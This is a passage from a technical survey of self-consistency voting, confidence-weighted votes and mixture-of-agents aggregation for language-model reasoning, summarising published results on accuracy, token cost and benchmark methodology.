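The same researchers tried to widen the margins by training the models without correct answers, rewarding each model for agreement among its own traces. After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed 67.2 traces instead of 74.9, and its accuracy with the full 100 rose from 62.2% to 85.6%. In their theory, training makes the most probable answer to each question even more probable. This explains why the model needed fewer traces, but it would not change the winner of a large vote, so the rise in accuracy must have another cause, perhaps more consistent formatting or skills that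 carried over from one problem to another.

### Power laws over a whole test set

The chance that the vote misses the most probable answer falls exponentially on a single question as the number of answers grows, but much more slowly when averaged over many questions. In *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025) explain that this happens because margins vary between questions.

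They measure how fast voting converges on a question by m = (√p₁ − √p₂)², the same quantity as in the tighter bound above, and approximate the error after x votes as exp(−mx). The questions still unsettled after x votes are mostly those with m below about 1/x, where √p₁ and √p₂ differ by less than about 1/√x. If questions are spread fairly evenly over these small gaps, the share still unsettled shrinks in proportion to 1/√x.

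The share of questions left unsettled falls as a power law in the number of votes, so the last few questions take many more votes to settle. If 16 votes per question leave 8% of a test set unsettled, getting down to 4% takes 64 votes and 2% takes 256. Each doubling of the votes therefore tends to help less, even when the right answer is the most probable one for every question.

Feng and colleagues tested the theory on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 stored answers per question. The decay rates they measured on individual questions correlated with m at 0.86 or higher. On open-ended questions, the error across the whole test set approached its limit along a power law. On multiple-choice questions, the error often fell and then rose again, as in Chen and colleagues' work. Feng and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice errors concentrate on a few wrong options, so a wrong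 answer leads on more questions.

### Dividing a budget among questions

Giving every question the same number of votes is wasteful if some need three and others need hundreds. Feng and colleagues calculate that if every question's margin were known, the best division of votes would make the error shrink in proportion to 1/x instead of 1/√x, where x is the number of votes. Halving the error would then take twice as many votes instead of four times as many. This division gives one or a few votes to clear questions and many to close ones. It gives none to questions whose two leading answers are almost tied, because those votes would settle more questions elsewhere.

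Real systems have to estimate the margins as they sample answers. An earlier method, Adaptive Self-Consistency, uses the counts for the two leading answers to calculate the probability that the runner-up is actually the model's more common answer. If both answers start out equally plausible, this probability is 34% when the count is 3 to 2 and 6% when it is 5 to 1. The method stops sampling answers to a question when the probability falls below a threshold.

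Feng and colleagues adapted this into Blend-ASC, which divides a fixed number of traces among a batch of questions. It ranks the questions by that probability and by a second measure that works better in large samples, then gives the next trace to the question ranked least certain overall. It gradually shifts weight from the first ranking to the second as the traces run out. To match the error of ordinary voting with 64 traces per question at a temperature of 0.8, Blend-ASC needed 6 to 26 traces, depending on the model and benchmark, or 6.8 times fewer on average. At a temperature of 1, it needed 3.1 times fewer.

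These savings come from simulations that used the stored answers and included only questions where the model's most probable answer was right. A live system cannot exclude the other questions, and on those, efficient sampling only reaches the wrong answer sooner.

*PETS* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the answer that an unlimited vote would pick. It defines a question's self-consistency rate as the probability that a vote over a limited number of traces picks that answer, and divides a total budget of traces among the questions to maximize the sum of these rates. When all the questions are available at the start, its software estimates each question's answer probabilities and repeatedly gives the next trace to the question it could help most.

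Many systems receive questions one at a time and must set each question's budget before seeing the next. For these, the software first collects four traces and uses the pattern of agreement, such as four matching answers or two pairs, to place the question in a difficulty group. Each group has its own budget. The software calculates these budgets from a set of earlier questions by repeatedly adding votes where they most improve the expected self-consistency rate.

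On GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-4B, the batch version of PETS needed 2,780 traces (about 14 per question) to match the reference vote on every question, while equal division needed 11,013 (about 56 per question). At 2,780 traces, equal division already matched the reference on 96% of questions and scored 68.9%, compared with 69.7% for PETS. The reference was a vote over 64 traces, so matching it on the closest questions took nearly as many, which makes equal division look especially wasteful. The comparison at 2,780 traces is more useful to an operator, and it shows a gain of 0.8 percentage points.

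The one-at-a-time version saved less. On the GPQA questions not needed to set the budgets, it used 4,662 traces, compared with 9,520 for equal division. On AIME 2025 with Qwen3-30B, it needed 504 traces, more than the 415 for equal division.

Liu and colleagues conclude that additional sampling brings little benefit when the majority is systematically wrong. In their results, when PETS matched the reference vote on all of GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B still got about 30% of the questions wrong, and it got 48% wrong on HMMT, a harder mathematics contest. Better allocation can settle votes with fewer samples, but these questions need a different source of answers or a way to check them.

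### Errors that all traces share

Voting corrects random slips, such as a dropped minus sign, because they affect only a few traces. But even independently sampled traces come from the same model and prompt, so most or all of them can share a mistaken assumption. In the marble question, a model that usually assumes the first marble goes back into the bag will usually answer 1/2, and sampling more traces will make that answer more likely to win the vote. A wrong figure in the prompt has the same effect.

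Accuracy per trace does not determine how much voting can help. Suppose two models both score 70% with a single trace. The first has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, so voting over many traces brings it close to 100%. The second always answers the same 70% of questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others, so voting leaves it at 70% regardless of the number of traces. Real models fall somewhere between the two.

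Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such fixed errors are. They counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but they made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Errors that voting cannot correct may therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. These errors often differ between models, which is one reason to combine answers from several.

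Written reasoning also makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which keeps the parameters the same, and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. For Qwen3-8B, this probability was 0.51 with reasoning and 0.38 without on MATH-500, and 0.77 with reasoning and 0.65 without on GPQA-Diamond. It was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks.

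Wrong answers that coincide more often are harder to outvote. But reasoning also makes fewer questions difficult. On average, fewer than half of the traces were right on 13.6% of questions with reasoning and 36.9% without. Althoubi concludes that the two effects roughly cancel in the share of the possible gain that voting achieves. A reasoning model therefore produces fewer wrong votes, but those that remain may look more convincing.

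*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examined how much of this agreement can be explained by repeatedly sampling a model that tends to give one particular wrong answer to each question. For GPT-4.1, this tendency accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong votes on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME.

### Vote share as a measure of confidence

Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022 that agreement among traces could also indicate how certain an answer is. Researchers often test such indicators with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An indicator no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

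By this measure, agreement works well on open-ended mathematics. With eight traces from Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, Althoubi found an AUROC of 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without. On his other four benchmarks combined, the figures were 0.81 and 0.87. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that a measure of the top answer's lead over the runner-up tended to be lower on MATH-500 problems with higher difficulty ratings. It is therefore reasonable to send a question to a stronger model or a person when the vote is split.

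Even when agreement ranks answers well, it does not give the probability that an answer is right. In the mixed test set above, all five votes agree on 13% of the questions, and the unanimous answer is right on only 69% of those. More traces would give a better estimate of how often the model produces an answer, which is different from the probability that the answer is correct.

The gap between agreement and correctness can be large on hard multiple-choice questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority was wrong 48% of the time. The model's average vote share was 0.89, but the correlation between vote share and correctness was only 0.20. No combination of model and benchmark in the study had a correlation above 0.6. Althoubi cautions that the data came from students' separate runs, with no record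 of the exact model versions, so the 48% is best taken as approximate.

Some of this agreement depends on where the options appear. According to Althoubi's summary of the same study, accuracy in one test fell from 50% to 29% when the options changed places. Shuffling the options between traces is an easy way to check for this. If the votes stay with the same letter rather than the same content, the original agreement was not evidence for the answer.

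Lucky guesses limit confidence estimates on multiple-choice questions too. Althoubi models a system that knows some answers and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, it knows a fraction K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers. A correct guess looks no different from a wrong one, so the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

For Gemma 3 12B on the four-option GPQA-Diamond, excluding unusable replies, the formula implies that 53% of the model's correct answers were guesses and that no confidence signal from its own output could score above 0.735. Agreement among its answers scored 0.605, which is weak, but less so when compared with that limit than with a perfect score.

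Self-consistent errors, in which every sample gives the same wrong answer, are the worst case. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 when the wrong answers varied between samples and 0.46 when they did not. The lower score follows almost directly from the definition, because samples agree completely on a self-consistent error but not on every correct answer, so the error often looks more certain.

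Voting does harm on some questions, so it would be useful to identify them and take a single trace instead. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested this idea on GPQA-Diamond with two small models. Using the correct answers to choose the best number of traces for each question raised accuracy by 14 to 17 percentage points over a single trace. This upper bound is too high because some of the choices only worked by luck, and cross-validation lowered it. Rules that used only agreement or entropy scored within 0.2 points of always voting over 64 traces.

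Vote share is most useful after an operator has measured how it relates to accuracy for a particular model and type of question. To do this, the operator collects votes on questions with known answers, groups the questions by vote share, and calculates the accuracy of each group. The resulting thresholds may not suit another model. Althoubi fitted a confidence score based on agreement and five other signals to Gemma 3, then applied it to Olmo 3, which belongs to another model family. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for a score fitted to Olmo 3 itself.

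## Giving some votes more weight than others

A weighted vote weights each trace by how reliable it seems, then adds up the weights for each answer. In 2022, Wang and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to each trace as its weight. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K with these weights and 74.4% with equal votes. The model assigned similar probabilities to its traces, so adding them up was almost the same as counting the traces. Later methods use signals that may differ more between right and wrong traces.

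### How weights can reverse a vote

If wᵢ is the weight of trace i, the vote returns

answer = arg maxₐ Σᵢ wᵢ 1(aᵢ = a).

In the marble question, suppose five of nine traces end in 1/2 and four in the right answer, 2/3.

| Answer | Weights of its traces | Plain vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 2/3 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 4 | 3.2 |

Four votes beat five only if their average weight is more than 1.25 times as high. Overturning a larger majority takes a larger difference in weight. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one right trace with a weight of 2 and four wrong traces, all with the same answer, with a weight of 1 each. The wrong answer wins by 4 to 2, even though the weights rank the right trace above all the wrong ones.

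Wang and colleagues' weight was the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

w = exp( (1/K) Σₖ log P(tₖ) ),

where K is the number of tokens in the trace and P(tₖ) is the probability of the k-th token given everything before it. Without the division by K, accuracy fell to 59.9%, probably because each extra token lowers the total and a long trace ends up with almost no weight.

The main signals differ in the access they need and in what they add to the cost.

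| Signal | Access needed | Extra work per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | Probability of each generated token | Almost none |
| Confidence the model states | Text only | A short follow-up prompt |
| Probability of the model answering "correct" when asked | Probability of one token | A short follow-up prompt |
| Least confident stretch of the trace | Probabilities of the leading candidates at every position | Almost none |
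| Same answer after cutting and regenerating | Full reasoning text, and a way to continue it | Generating the last part again |
| Score from a trained verifier | Labelled traces for training | Running the verifier |

### Asking the model about its own answer

In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) developed CISC, which follows each finished trace with a short prompt asking the model to rate its answer. The rating can be a number from 0 to 100 or a choice between 0 and 1. In the most effective version, P(True), the software uses the probability the model gave to "1", regardless of which digit it wrote. With a KV cache, the rating adds about 20 input tokens and one output token per trace.

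These scores also tend to be close together, so CISC spreads them out. It gives a trace with confidence cᵢ a weight proportional to exp(cᵢ/T), where T is a temperature that the operator tunes. Scores of 0.90 and 0.87 differ by about 3%, but with T at 0.1 the first trace gets 1.35 times the weight of the second, so four traces at 0.90 would outvote five at 0.87. A very high T gives nearly the same result as a plain vote, while a very low T selects the answer of the most confident trace.

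The researchers tested nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on about 17,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. With P(True), ten traces were on average as accurate as 18.6 traces with equal votes. When both methods used ten traces, CISC's average accuracy was 1.1% higher in relative terms, or about one percentage point at most. The relative gain was largest, at 2.0%, on MATH, a set of competition problems. When models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 and T was left untuned at 1, CISC did worse than a plain vote. Returning the single most confident answer was worse still, lowering accuracy by 4.5%.

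To see what the scores reflected, two doctoral students reviewed 90 responses without knowing the scores or the right answers. They found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the low-confidence responses and 33% of the high-confidence ones. Low-confidence responses were more likely to reach a result that matched none of the options or to leave a calculation unfinished.

### DeepConf: finding the least confident stretch

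One bad step can ruin a long trace without changing its average confidence much. DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore looks at parts of the trace. It defines the confidence at position i as

Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j),

where j runs over the k most probable tokens. The value is high when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the logarithms for the others are then large negative numbers. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.3, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8.

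The software averages these values over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens. The lowest window average in a trace is called its lowest group confidence. An alternative measure, tail confidence, averages only the values for the last 2,048 tokens. The offline version of DeepConf waits for every trace to finish, keeps the most confident 10% or 90%, and takes a weighted vote among those.

Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 traces per question, repeatedly drew 512 of them, and averaged the results over 64 runs. They tested five open reasoning models on four mathematics contests and also tested three of those models on GPQA-Diamond.

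| Method, with 512 traces | Average accuracy over 23 model–benchmark pairs |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 83.0% |
| Weights from lowest group confidence, all traces | 83.0% |
| Weights from tail confidence, all traces | 83.2% |
| Lowest group confidence, top 10% of traces | 84.4% |
| Tail confidence, top 10% of traces | 84.5% |
| Confidence in the first tenth of the trace, top 10% of traces | 81.9% |

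The weights alone did almost nothing. The gain came from discarding nine traces in ten, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero.

Discarding so many answers can also lower accuracy. Keeping the top 10% by tail confidence raised GPT-OSS-120B from 97.0% to 99.9% on the 2025 AIME but lowered it from 92.9% to 88.9% on the 2025 HMMT. Each contest has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. When answers were ranked by lowest group confidence instead, keeping the top 10% helped in 12 of 20 mathematics comparisons, by up to 9.4 points, and hurt in the other eight, by up to 4.7. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to questions where the model is confident in a wrong answer. Keeping the top 90% changed accuracy by less than a point.

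### DeepConf's online version

The online version saves tokens by stopping low-confidence traces before they finish. It first completes 16 traces, records the lowest group confidence of each, and uses these values to set a threshold. It then stops any later trace as soon as the confidence of its current window drops below that threshold. DeepConf-low sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the recorded values, so it stops about nine in ten later traces if the first 16 are typical. DeepConf-high uses the 10th percentile and stops about one in ten. The software starts no new traces once the leading answer holds 95% of the total weight or the budget runs out.

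With a budget of 512 traces, DeepConf-low used 43% to 85% fewer tokens than a plain vote on the mathematics contests. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-8B used 78% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 86.7% to 92.5%, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 4.4 points on the 2025 AIME. DeepConf-high used 16% to 59% fewer tokens, with little change in accuracy.

Ending weak traces accounts for only part of the saving. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, ending them reduced the total from 200 million tokens to 140 million, and the 95% rule then reduced it to 66 million. With a budget of 32 traces, half of them for the warm-up, the 95% rule saved only a further 15%. The rule saves less in a system that starts all its traces at once, because the system has already generated much of the text by the time the votes agree.

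Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, independently tested DeepConf-low with 64 traces. It used 24% to 49% fewer tokens than a plain vote in all 15 comparisons across three models. Accuracy rose in seven and fell in eight. DeepConf was slower in six of the 15. With Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GPQA-Diamond, it used 47% fewer tokens, but the average wait rose from 1,081 to 1,285 seconds. One likely reason is that the other 48 traces cannot start until the slowest of the first 16 has finished.

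### Prefix consistency: cutting a trace and running it again

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) weights answers by whether they recur when the model rewrites the end of a trace. The method cuts a finished trace at 75% of its length and has the model write the rest again. If both endings give the same answer, that answer gets a weight of 1. If they differ, each answer gets a smaller weight, 1/8 in the version that did best on the hardest problems. The second ending can also add an answer that no original trace reached.

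The method works if right answers reappear more often than wrong ones. They did in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks. The table shows the results for FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of difficult science problems, with a budget of one million tokens per question, including the regenerated text.

| Model | Right answers that reappear | Wrong answers that reappear | Plain vote | Prefix consistency |
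|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 22.3% | 49.5% | 50.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4% | 14.0% | 52.3% | 53.7% |
| Nemotron3-30B | 50.9% | 24.7% | 46.8% | 48.6% |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0% | 37.5% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Ministral3-14B | 56.4% | 26.0% | 14.1% | 17.4% |

With two possible answers, it is easy to work out when the method succeeds. Let p be the probability that a trace is right, and let r_C and r_W be the rates at which right and wrong answers reappear. When the answer changes, both answers get the same small weight and cancel out. Only the repeated answers decide the vote, so with enough traces the right one wins if p·r_C is greater than (1 − p)·r_W, or

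p > r_W / (r_C + r_W).

At GPT-OSS-120B's average rates, the right answer would need a probability of only 25%, instead of the 50% that a plain vote requires. For Nemotron2-9B it would need 45%, so the method can help only slightly. The measured gains are smaller than these thresholds suggest, because the rates vary from question to question and a plain vote can already succeed below 50% on open-ended questions, where the wrong votes are split.

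Iwase and colleagues report that prefix consistency matched the best accuracy of a plain vote with 4.6 times fewer tokens in the median case and up to 21 times fewer. The savings depend on how close the target is to that best accuracy. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, a plain vote needs 107,000 tokens per question to reach 48.4% and 2.5 million to reach 49.8%. Prefix consistency needed about half the tokens at the lower target and 21 times fewer at the higher one.

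On easier benchmarks, simpler signals sometimes did better. Asking GPT-OSS-20B to rate each answer 0 or 1 gave 95.1% on BRUMO, a university-run mathematics contest, compared with 93.1% for prefix consistency. Prefix consistency also lengthens the wait, because regenerating the last quarter of a trace cannot begin until the original trace has ended. The method cannot be used with the many commercial services that hide the reasoning text or return only a summary.

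### Trained verifiers

A verifier is a model trained on traces labelled right or wrong to estimate whether a new trace is right. Its estimates can be used directly as vote weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers needed verifiers because a model's own probabilities separated right from wrong solutions poorly. They cite a fine-tuned GPT-3 that scored 35% on GSM8K without a verifier and 55% with one of the same size. That verifier ranked solutions, so the result does not measure the effect of weighting a vote. A verifier can be very small. Liang and colleagues train a two-layer network on the model's internal states and use it to weight the final vote.

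Training can instead improve the confidence that the model states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tests a weighted vote from such a model on trivia questions from TriviaQA. With 16 samples, the weighted vote scored 79.05%, compared with 78.59% for a plain vote and 77.75% for the most confident single answer. At least one sample was right on 87.19% of questions, so weighting achieved about a twentieth of the possible gain over the plain vote. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), weighting changed average accuracy by +1.5, +0.4 or −0.8 points, depending on how the model had been trained. The model that lost accuracy used only a few coarse confidence levels, so its weights were nearly uninformative.

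### When the model is confident and wrong

A weighted vote needs confidence scores that separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Scores can predict which questions a model will get right without doing this. In an example from Taubenfeld and colleagues, a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and it gives every trace a confidence of 95% or 5% to match. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but all traces for the same question get the same weight, so weighting doesn't change the vote.

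Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models, using four ways to calculate confidence from token probabilities. Averaged over each whole trace, confidence was always better at separating easy questions from hard ones than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, it separated right from wrong answers at close to chance level. Part of the reason is that confidence also depends on the kind of text. Digits, symbols and formatting score higher than words, so a trace with many formulas can get a higher confidence score whether or not its answer is right. The first version of *When Self-Consistency Backfires* concluded that confidence does not track correctness, but a later version withdrew this claim for comparisons between questions.

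In some models, wrong answers tend to get higher confidence scores than right ones. In Iwase and colleagues' tests of Ministral3-14B, tail confidence had an AUROC of 0.35 to 0.42, so a wrong trace usually scored higher than a right trace for the same question. Althoubi found that higher answer-token probability predicted right answers from Qwen3-8B when its reasoning mode was off, but wrong answers when it was on.

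Althoubi also tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight traces per question. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Five did before correction, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted answer was right in 56.3% of cases. Even if each of those right answers had replaced a wrong one, accuracy would have risen by only 0.8 points on average.

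This is consistent with the CISC results. A gain of one point or less is detectable on 17,000 questions but not on the 90 AIME problems in Althoubi's study. CISC also used older models, which made more mistakes. When weights help, the gain is probably small, except on hard problems where a signal clearly separates right traces from wrong ones.

### Checking weights on held-out questions

An operator can test whether a signal is worth using on questions that have known answers and resemble those users will ask. The first check is Taubenfeld and colleagues' within-question discrimination. Among all pairs of one right and one wrong trace for the same question, it is the percentage in which the right trace has the higher score. A result near 50% means the weights are noise, and one below 50% means they favour wrong answers. In the CISC tests, P(True) reached 62.3% and produced the largest gains,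 while the 0-or-1 rating reached 52.2% and produced the smallest, although it was the best calibrated.

The part of the trace that the score covers also matters. Zhou and colleagues found that the start of a trace mostly indicates how hard the question is, while the end contains most of the information about whether the answer is right. They used early confidence to decide how many traces to generate and late confidence to weight the votes. This method scored 79.5% and used 82% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 256 traces, which scored 78.7%. The token saving came from the early scores, while the benefit of weighting varied by model.

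The operator should then choose the temperature or cut-off on one part of the questions and compare the weighted and plain votes on the rest, using the same total number of tokens for each. Only questions where the two votes differ provide evidence about which is better. If weighting changes the outcome on 1.5% of questions, 1,000 questions will yield about 15 such cases. Assuming one of the two votes is right in each case, the weighted vote has to be right in at least 12 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. The operator should repeat the comparison whenever the model, its reasoning mode or the type of question changes.

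## Having models read one another's answers

A vote can only select one of the existing answers, but a model that reads them can write a new one. The result then depends on how well that model judges what it reads, which is harder to predict than a count of votes.

### The mixture-of-agents design

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that introduced self-consistency, introduced mixture-of-agents (MoA) in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. They noticed that a model tends to write a better answer after seeing other models' answers, even when those answers are worse than what it would have written alone. They call this tendency collaborativeness.

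MoA repeats the effect in layers. The proposers answer first, and each model in the next layer receives the question and all their answers before writing its own. Further layers do the same, and the last contains only the aggregator, whose answer goes to the user. MoA requires no extra training and no access to the models' internals.

If x₁ is the user's question and layer i contains n models, the text that the layer passes on is

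yᵢ = ⊕ⱼ [Aᵢ,ⱼ(xᵢ)] + x₁, with xᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ.

Aᵢ,ⱼ(xᵢ) is the answer model j in layer i gives to the input xᵢ. The symbol ⊕ means placing all n answers in a fixed prompt, and the plus sign means joining text. Each layer therefore receives the original question and the previous layer's answers, but no earlier answers. If every model in the second layer leaves out a fact, the third layer cannot recover it from the first layer's answers.

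The prompt instructs the model to combine responses from several open-source models into one accurate, comprehensive and well-structured response. It warns that some of the information may be biased or wrong, so the model should evaluate it critically instead of copying it. The candidate answers follow in a numbered list without the models' names. Researchers still use this prompt for comparison. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) adapts it to questions with one answer by requesting reasoning and a final answer, and by letting the model simply agree with one of the responses.

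### Counting calls and tokens

The main version of MoA has three layers and six open models: Qwen1.5-110B, Qwen1.5-72B, WizardLM 8x22B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and DBRX. All six answer in the first layer and again in the second, and Qwen1.5-110B writes the final answer. One question therefore takes 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 calls. A cheaper version, MoA-Lite, leaves out the middle layer and needs only seven calls.

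Reading adds more tokens than writing. Suppose each answer is 500 tokens long. The 13 calls write 6,500 tokens, compared with 500 for one model answering alone. Each of the seven models that read must also process six answers, or 3,000 tokens, which adds 21,000 input tokens before counting the question and the instructions. In general, n models in L layers make n(L − 1) + 1 calls, and if each answer has a tokens, they read

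a × n × (n(L − 2) + 1)

tokens of other models' text. Doubling the number of models from six to 12 nearly doubles the calls, to 25, but raises the reading from 21,000 tokens to 78,000. Input tokens are cheaper, but different models cannot share a KV cache, so each has to process the same six answers for itself.

The layers also run one after another, and the user sees nothing until the last one starts writing. Wang and colleagues suggest using fewer layers to shorten the wait, since the first round of reading improves the answer most.

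### The original results and what they measure

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions typical of what people ask chatbots, the three-layer system had a length-controlled win rate of 65.1%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best single model in the comparison, had 57.5%, and MoA-Lite had 59.3%. Qwen1.5-110B alone had 43.9%, so reading the other models' answers added about 21 points. These models are more than two years old, so the scores matter mainly as evidence about the method.

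For each instruction in this benchmark, a GPT-4 Turbo judge sees one response from the system under test and one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that it prefers the first. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, not the percentage of correct answers. The judge never compared MoA's responses directly with GPT-4o's.

The judge favours long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that the baseline model could move its own win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% just by receiving an instruction to be concise or detailed. To correct for this, they fitted the judge's preferences with the formula

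P(preferred) = logistic( M + φ tanh(Δ/s) + D ),

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). M is the difference in quality between the two models, Δ is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of that difference, φ is the strength of the length effect, and D adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. Setting Δ to zero gives an estimate of what the judge would have preferred if both responses had been equally long. With this correction, the same change of instruction moved the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking of models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

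When GPT-4o replaced Qwen as MoA's final aggregator, the ordinary win rate rose from 59.8% to 78.7%, but the length-controlled win rate rose only from 65.1% to 65.7%. Most of the apparent improvement probably came from longer answers.

Even after correcting for length, a model judge's preference does not measure correctness. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had model judges rate responses overall and for correctness, completeness, conciseness, safety and style. Across the models it compared, the style scores were perfectly correlated with the overall scores. An aggregator whose prompt asks for a comprehensive, well-structured reply is therefore likely to please such a judge even if it has removed no errors. MoA's results were more mixed on two other benchmarks that also use model judges. It averaged 9.25 out of 10 on MT-Bench, close to GPT-4o's 9.19 and below GPT-4 Turbo's 9.31. On FLASK,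 which scores 12 skills separately, it beat GPT-4o on correctness and factuality but was less concise.

The MATH benchmark does measure correct answers. In this test, all six models served as proposers and each took a turn as the aggregator.

| Aggregator | Alone | After reading once | After reading twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B | 42.8% | 52.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 50.0% | 57.0% | 57.6% |
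| WizardLM 8x22B | 54.4% | 57.4% | 58.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 28.2% | 53.4% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.6% | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| DBRX | 31.4% | 45.6% | 52.2% |

Every model improved, mostly after the first time it read the others' answers. The weakest models gained most, as might be expected, since they can copy from stronger ones. The best combined score, 58.4%, was four points above the best model alone. The results do not include a majority vote over the same answers, so it is unclear whether having models read one another's answers works better than voting.

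### Proposers, aggregators and the number of answers

Wang and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time to find out what produced the gain on AlpacaEval. They first had the aggregator pick the best of the six candidates instead of writing a new answer. Writing a new answer scored much higher, so the gain didn't come only from choosing a good candidate.

They then varied the number of proposers, using two layers with Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator. The win rate was 47.8% with one proposer, 58.8% with two, 58.0% with three and 61.3% with six. They describe this as a steady increase, although the rate dips slightly at three. The second proposer added 11 points and the next four together added 2.5, so a small mixture may provide most of the benefit. Six samples from a single model helped less, reaching 56.7%.

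Models that write good answers are not always good at combining them. The table shows each model's length-controlled win rate when it answers alone, when it combines all six models' answers, and when it is the only source of the answers that Qwen1.5-110B combines.

| Model | Alone | As aggregator | As only proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 36.6% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
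| WizardLM 8x22B | 51.3% | 52.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4% | 45.0% | 60.6% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30.9% | 48.4% | 54.8% |
| DBRX | not reported | 41.5% | 55.1% |

WizardLM was the best model alone and the best proposer, but reading six candidate answers improved its answers by less than two points. Qwen1.5-72B, which was much weaker alone, gained almost 23 points. An operator should therefore choose an aggregator by testing how well each model aggregates answers, instead of picking the one that scores highest alone.

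### What an aggregator keeps

Wang and colleagues measured how closely the aggregator's answer resembled each candidate. One of their measures, BLEU, counts short sequences of words that two texts share. The aggregator's answer tended to resemble the candidates that the GPT-4 judge preferred, both by BLEU and by two other measures of similarity. This suggests that aggregators borrow more from better answers, although an aggregator that ignored the candidates and wrote a good answer might also resemble the good ones.

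In the paper's examples, the combined answers borrow directly from other models' answers. One user wanted to talk about "Smooth", describing it as a song by Rob Thomas. Qwen1.5-110B's first answer had a preference score of 0.35, and WizardLM's had 0.99. Qwen's combined answer kept much of the wording of its first answer, but added WizardLM's point that the song spent 12 weeks at the top of the US chart and Llama 3's explanation that it was a collaboration with Carlos Santana. This combined answer scored 0.99. In another example, about becoming an author, no candidate scored above 0.16 and the combined answer scored 0.33.

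In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what survives when one recent model combines the answers of others. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered 100 research questions without search, and Grok 4.6 combined the three answers to each question in one call. A separate model then checked every answer against a detailed list of points that a good response should contain.

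| Candidates that made the point | Share of these points in the combined answer |
|---|---|
| All three | 97.4% |
| Two | 79.6% |
| One | 43.7% |
| None | 2.4% |

The aggregator worked partly like a vote on each point. It kept almost everything the candidates agreed on, dropped more than half of the points found in only one candidate, and added very little. This would also remove some isolated errors, but it weakens the argument that an aggregator can keep a good idea that is missing from most of the candidates.

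The combined answers scored 69.1 out of 100 on average, compared with 50.2 for Grok alone and 70.5 for Claude Opus 5 alone. Reading the candidate answers helped a weaker aggregator a great deal but did not lift the system above its best proposer. The three candidates and the combined answer used about 52,600 output tokens per question, while Claude Opus 5 alone used 24,000.

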